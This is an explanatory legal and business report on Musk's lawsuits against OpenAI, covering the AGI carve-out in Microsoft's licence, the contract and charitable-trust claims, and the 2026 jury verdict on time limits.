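Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI instead of a yes-or-no test, according to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*. They put ChatGPT and its main rivals at Level 1, "Emerging", and found no general system at a higher level. Level 2 requires a system to do at least as well as the median skilled adult. This scale describes GPT-4 better than "AGI" or "not AGI", but it would not have helped a judge, who would have had to decide whether Microsoft's licence covered the model.

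### Could the board still decide?

Musk argued that a court had to step in because the board could no longer be trusted to judge whether GPT-4 was AGI. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, writing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invited Altman and Brockman to run a new laboratory at Microsoft and offered jobs to any OpenAI staff who followed. Musk claimed that Microsoft could put heavy pressure on the directors because it had paid only a fraction of the $10 billion it had promised OpenAI and supplied the computing that OpenAI needed to operate. Fortune reported that Microsoft helped drive the effort to bring Altman back.

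Altman returned within five days. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Toner and McCauley both advised a research centre on AI governance. Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive, stayed, and the new members included Bret Taylor, another technology executive, and the economist Larry Summers. Musk alleged that Altman had chosen the new board with Microsoft's approval. He thought its members lacked the expertise to recognise AGI, and he wrote that AGI would be like "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, always a day away. He thought the board had "every reason to delay" declaring AGI because a declaration would cut Microsoft off.

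The conflict of interest was real, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was AGI. The earlier board, which Musk praised for its independence and knowledge of AI, had eight months after GPT-4's release to declare it AGI and did not. OpenAI also had a reason to declare AGI, since doing so would have freed it from sharing its best technology with Microsoft. In June 2025, The Information reported that Microsoft wanted the AGI carve-out removed and that OpenAI was refusing.

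Musk also alleged, on information and belief, that the board had dismissed Altman partly because OpenAI had made a breakthrough towards AGI. There is little evidence for this. The directors did not mention AGI when they announced the dismissal. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted over product safety or the pace of development. Musk could fairly object that the new board had commissioned the review, but he cited only news reports to support his own claim.

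### Q* and the motion to strike

The supposed breakthrough was Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). In November 2023 Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written a letter warning about its power, and that it could solve mathematics problems at the level of a schoolchild. Musk conceded that it was "not clear what Q* is". He hinted at a link to A*, a standard method for finding a path through a maze. A* can abandon dead ends in a way that GPT-4 could not. On this basis he asked the court to rule that Q*, or another model in development, was AGI.

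OpenAI answered the GPT-4 claim with the brief denial in its March application, where Altman and Brockman used Musk's own definition of AGI. It went further on Q* in its motion to strike. According to Local News Matters, it argued that Musk did not even know what Q* was and wanted the court to hold a hypothetical and formless inquiry, when a court's job is to decide actual disputes. Musk answered that the board would never declare the technology to be AGI, so if a court could not examine it while it was "in development", it would always be in development.

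OpenAI had the stronger argument about Q*. A judge could hardly decide whether Q* was AGI when nobody had described the system in court and people define AGI in several ways. This objection was much weaker for GPT-4, which customers had been using for almost a year.

Musk's fear about Q* also turned out to be exaggerated. In July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* had been renamed Strawberry, and in September OpenAI released o1, the first model to come out of that work. A court could then have tested o1 like any other product, but Musk had already withdrawn the state suit.

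### Why the federal trial did not settle the question

Musk repeated the request when he filed the federal suit in August 2024, but only as a fallback. He first asked the court to declare Microsoft's licence void. If the court found the licence valid, he wanted a ruling that GPT-4, its later versions GPT-4T and GPT-4o, and other next-generation models were AGI and therefore not covered by it. He no longer named Q*.

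Three months later, *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) still objected that the board had never found AGI and that this gave Microsoft "unfettered access" to OpenAI's technology, but it no longer asked the court to make the finding itself. Musk and Zilis had also just added Microsoft as a defendant, so Musk gave up the request when a ruling could have bound the company it was aimed at. *Second Amended Complaint* (Musk, 2025) did not restore the request, and the 2026 trial took place without it.

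### The end of the carve-out

In December 2024, *The Information* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. *Wired* added in June 2025 that this was a second test, called "sufficient AGI", which needed Microsoft's agreement. OpenAI's board could still declare AGI on its own under the company's usual definition.

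If these reports are right, the contract contained a profit test when Musk sued, and GPT-4 was far from meeting it. Musk and Zilis put OpenAI's 2023 revenue, before costs, at $1.6 billion. The test is also a poor measure of intelligence, since a company might earn $100 billion from a system well short of human ability, or lose money on a brilliant one.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms that took the final decision away from OpenAI's board. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. This partly answered Musk's complaint that the board had a motive to stay silent, though the panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration. A finding of AGI also mattered much less than before, because Microsoft now had rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after AGI. Verification would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-share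 payments to Microsoft and, if it came before 2030, Microsoft's access to confidential research methods.

The companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. OpenAI did not mention AGI in the announcement, but The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was gone. The published terms fit that report, because the licence and the payments now end on fixed dates, whether or not anyone decides that OpenAI has built AGI.

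## Was there an agreement, and could Musk enforce it?

Musk had no signed contract with OpenAI, and in May 2025 a federal judge ruled that his emails with the other founders did not amount to one. He had a better argument that his donations created a charitable trust, which would have required OpenAI to use the money for its intended purpose. The judge let him bring that claim, although donors usually cannot sue a charity over its purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had brought it too late and did not decide whether the trust existed.

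### The documents behind the Founding Agreement

*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025) lists the four elements of a claim for breach of contract in California: a contract existed, the plaintiff kept his side of it or had an excuse, the defendant broke it, and the breach harmed the plaintiff. Musk had given OpenAI a lot of money, which helped him with the second element, but he had more trouble showing that a contract existed.

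Musk relied heavily on OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and on the June 2015 email to which he replied "Agree on all." The certificate states the corporation's purpose, not its obligations to a particular donor. On openness, it provides only that OpenAI "will seek to open source technology" for the public's benefit "when applicable". Under that wording, OpenAI could try and fail, or decide that open sourcing was not applicable to GPT-4.

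Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, called this a "loose commitment" in a March 2024 article that he shared with Brakman Reiser, a professor at Brooklyn Law School. He thought OpenAI could point to the free version of ChatGPT as a public benefit. He also noted that a nonprofit may sell goods or services to pay for its work, and that OpenAI's founding documents do not require every activity to benefit the public.

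The June 2015 email looks more like a bargain, since Altman made a proposal and Musk accepted it. But Musk replied almost six months before the nonprofit existed, and Altman's plan left open which work OpenAI would publish. Even if they agreed to start a nonprofit, that didn't include a promise never to set up a for-profit company under it.

In its demurrer, OpenAI called the Founding Agreement "make-believe". It argued that Musk could not sue on the agreement because he had not described a written, oral or implied contract. Musk answered that the certificate and the emails together recorded the agreement, and he cited an earlier case in which a corporate charter had supported a contract claim, according to Local News Matters. He wanted the court to wait until after discovery to decide whether a contract existed.

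Musk was right that a contract can consist of several documents. But reading vague documents together does not make them precise, and a judge can sometimes tell from the words alone that nobody made a binding promise. His better hope was the low standard at this stage, when a judge must accept the facts a plaintiff alleges, but not unsupported conclusions.

Musk's fallback claim, promissory estoppel, would have helped if the court thought he had given the money without receiving anything in exchange. But it required a clear promise, and the 2015 documents were vague. Altman's and Brockman's reassurances in 2017 were clearer, but by then Musk had given most of the money.

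### Why a donor usually cannot sue

Even if OpenAI had made a clear promise about its mission, Musk would still have had trouble establishing standing, the right to bring a particular claim. Unlike a company's shareholders, who can sue its directors, a charity's donors usually cannot sue its leaders for neglecting its purpose. Generally, only the charity's other directors or officers and the state attorney general can do so.

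Brakman Reiser thought that Musk's claim "may or may not be right" but that he was "surely the wrong person to bring it". She explained that donors cannot sue over how a charity uses their money unless the document recording the gift lets them. Even then, in her view, they cannot challenge whether the charity is following its overall mission. The rule is meant to prevent nuisance suits and suits by competitors who might use the courts to take value from a charity, and Musk owned a competitor.

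She also acknowledged that attorneys general have small budgets, and that one who took on OpenAI would face an expensive fight with several billionaires. If the attorney general does nothing and the directors are the people accused, nobody may be left to enforce the charity's purpose.

Lohr and Local News Matters rated Musk's chances higher that spring, but only his chances of surviving the demurrer. Neither answered Brakman Reiser's objection.

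Musk tried to avoid the rule by relying on section 17510.8 of California's Business and Professions Code. Under that section, a charity that accepts a donation holds it in a charitable trust and must use it for the purpose it declared when it asked for the money. It also creates a fiduciary relationship, a legal duty of loyalty, between the charity and the person it asks. Musk could therefore claim that OpenAI owed him a duty even without a contract. But the section does not state that a donor may sue to enforce the duty, so OpenAI could still argue that enforcement was the attorney general's responsibility.

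### The attorney general's refusal

State law let California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigate whether OpenAI was keeping to its charitable purposes, because OpenAI had registered with his office's Registry of Charitable Trusts in August 2017. He did not join the state suit.

Musk and Zilis later asked Bonta to make them relators, private people who sue in the state's name with the attorney general's permission. His office refused in a letter it served on 14 April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025) reported that the office did not see how Musk's action served the public interest.

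MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) reported that Caitlin Noble, the deputy who wrote the letter, added that a relator should generally have no personal stake, while Musk apparently "seeks the charitable assets for his own use". Her suspicion was reasonable, because two months earlier Musk and other buyers had offered $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. In June she declined to reconsider, telling his lawyers she was replying only "as a courtesy", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025). Noble was deciding only whether Musk should speak for the state and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its duties as a charity.

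### A wider case in federal court

The state court ruled on neither the contract nor standing, so Musk's federal suit, filed in August 2024, is the best guide to how strong his claims were. He changed lawyers before filing it, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Judge's ruling gives Musk green light to press forward*. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* classifies it as a racketeering case. The state suit had five claims, while the federal suit had 26 after Musk amended it in November, including fraud, false advertising, antitrust violations and breach of contract.

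The Founding Agreement had been the basis of the first case, but breach of contract was now only one of Musk's many claims. The fraud claim allowed him to use the same emails without proving that they formed a contract. He had to prove instead that Altman and Brockman had made promises they did not mean to keep.

Musk's first test was his request for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company while the case went on. To get one, he had to show that he was likely to win. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused on 4 March in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). She found the emails "highly suggestive" but noted that apart from them "no contract or gifting document with terms and conditions exists". There was also evidence that Musk had himself considered making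 OpenAI a for-profit company. She called his chances on the charitable trust claim "a toss-up".

The judge treated the certificate of incorporation mainly as evidence of what the public stood to lose. If a trust existed, she wrote, the public would benefit from an order protecting it, and she offered Musk an early trial on that claim. She found that he had standing as a settlor, the person who creates a trust. But she dismissed a claim of self-dealing because he and Zilis were not directors, officers or current members of OpenAI, and the attorney general had not made them relators, private parties allowed to sue on the state's behalf.

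Musk argued in the state suit that several documents together formed a contract, and he made the same argument in federal court about emails from 2015 to 2019. Both sides agreed that no single document was a contract. On 1 May 2025 the federal judge dismissed his claim for breach of an express contract, meaning one that the parties put into words. She rejected his argument without giving detailed reasons and did not let him try again.

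The judge let Musk proceed with a claim of implied contract, meaning one formed by the parties' conduct. At this stage she was deciding only whether he had plausibly alleged such a contract, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* pointed out. She dismissed the racketeering claims but let him rewrite some of the claims she had rejected. In August she permanently dismissed the rewritten claims, according to The American Bazaar.

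Musk never took his implied contract claim to trial either. In October 2025, after the judge ordered him to choose between that claim and unjust enrichment, he chose unjust enrichment and was no longer suing OpenAI for breach of contract. In an unjust enrichment claim, a court treats the parties as though they had a contract, to stop one of them from unfairly keeping a benefit.

### Musk's donations as a charitable trust

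Musk had more success with the charitable trust. In January 2026 OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and argued again that a donor has no standing. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, she traced how California law had loosened:

- In 1964 the state's Supreme Court ruled in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* that the attorney general was not the only person who could enforce a charitable trust. Someone with a "sufficient special interest" could sue too.
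- In 2005 an appeal court let a donor sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The donor complained that the university had not filled the post with a qualified person.
- In 2012 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of the law, listed settlors among those who may sue. Its previous summary had excluded them.

This reading of the cases is reasonable but open to dispute. The plaintiffs in *Holt* were trustees. The UCLA donor had a written agreement that would have moved the professorship to another medical school if UCLA broke the terms, whereas Musk had emails. The judge also departed from Brakman Reiser's view that donors cannot enforce a charity's overall mission. The judge thought a donor could create a trust by attaching a condition that matched what the charity already did, such as staying open source and nonprofit.

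OpenAI also argued that Musk had not given it the money directly. His donations, including $12.7 million for office rent, went partly through a charity linked to Y Combinator and partly through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund takes an immediate tax deduction, gives up ownership of the money, and advises the fund on which charities should get it. OpenAI cited a case in which a donor had unsuccessfully sued his own fund over its fees. The judge thought that case was different because Musk was suing the charity that received the money, and the funds had followed his advice.

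The judge left the jury to decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust. A gift to a charity can create one if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. At trial, Musk produced messages from 2015 in which Altman asked him for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they had to discuss governance because he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction", according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Weeks later, Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit.

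The exchange shows that Musk cared how OpenAI would use his money, but he asked for a discussion and didn't state terms. The jury instructions also gave him a fairly demanding example to match. In January the judge had written that a gift to a hospital "to support medical research" was specific enough, but she gave the jury the example of a gift for research "on a particular disease", Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* reported.

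OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that the nonprofit now held a stake worth about $200 billion. That is a good answer to the accusation that the defendants looted a charity, but a weaker one to the claim that OpenAI broke the conditions of Musk's donations, because a charity can grow rich and still break the terms of a gift.

### The time limit

Fortune (2026) reported that the judge let Musk drop his fraud claims three days before jury selection began on 27 April 2026. He kept his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and his claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. He sought up to $134 billion and asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charitable arm.

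California gives a plaintiff three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for this kind of unjust enrichment. Each period starts when the plaintiff knows, or should know, that he has a claim. Musk sued on 5 August 2024, so the jury had to decide whether he knew, or should have known, of his trust claim before 5 August 2021 and of his unjust enrichment claim before 5 August 2022. For Microsoft, which he sued in November 2024, the date was 14 November 2021.

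OpenAI pointed to 2017, when Musk by his own account began to suspect that he was being "swindled", and to 2019, when it announced its for-profit subsidiary. Musk pointed to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023. The table applies the three-year limit to both of his suits, assuming he could have brought the trust claim in the state suit.

| If Musk should first have known from | Federal suit (cut-off 5 August 2021) | State suit (cut-off end of February 2021) |
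|---|---|---|
| His suspicions in 2017 | Too late | Too late |
| Altman's draft terms for the subsidiary, August 2018 | Too late | Too late |
| The announcement of the subsidiary, March 2019 | Too late | Too late |
| Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3, September 2020 | Too late | Too late |
| Microsoft's further $2 billion investment, March 2021 | Too late | In time |
| Microsoft's $10 billion investment, January 2023 | In time | In time |

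Musk lost a little over five months by withdrawing the state suit and filing again. This would have mattered only if the jury thought he should first have known he had a claim between the end of February and August 2021. Neither side's main argument put the date in those months, so the withdrawal probably did not cause him to lose the case. FindLaw reported that the jury found he knew before 2021, which would confirm that the delay made no difference, but the jurors only had to mark whether each claim was too late, not give a date.

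Musk's public comments from September 2020 were awkward for his case. When Microsoft got its exclusive licence to GPT-3, he wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". At trial he described three phases of growing suspicion, the last beginning around 2022, but in The Ringer's (2026) view this made little impression on the jury. His lawyer, Steven Molo, called the 2023 deal a "horse of a different color" because it gave Microsoft much more than earlier deals had.

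Molo's argument about the size of the deal had some merit. But Musk was now suing over OpenAI's general shift toward profit, much of which had happened by 2020. His state complaint had been narrower, and every breach it listed dated from 2023. That complaint would have been easier to defend on timing, though he would still have needed a contract or a trust.

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims against OpenAI too late. Their verdict form had eight questions, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict* (2026). Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* explains that they answered "yes" to the two about the time limit and skipped the rest. The jurors therefore did not decide whether Musk had created a trust, whether anyone had breached it, or whether his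 own conduct should count against him.

The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it from the bench and dismissed the claim against Microsoft too. She said the evidence for the jury's finding was substantial enough that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". She promised a short written ruling.

### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). His lawyers were preparing the appeal by 26 May (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). The judge suggested that Musk might have difficulty winning the appeal (Fortune, 2026). When he should have known about his claim is largely a question of fact, and appeal courts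 seldom overturn a trial court's findings of fact.

The antitrust claims may also affect the timing of an appeal. The judge set them aside for a second phase, and a losing party in federal court usually cannot appeal until the judge has resolved every claim, unless she enters a separate judgment on some of them. Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that she issued an order in July 2026 that could lead to a hearing of the antitrust claims. They doubted that these claims would get far, partly because of her scepticism. When she refused the injunction in March 2025, she wrote that Musk and xAI "woefully failed" to support one of their antitrust theories with evidence.
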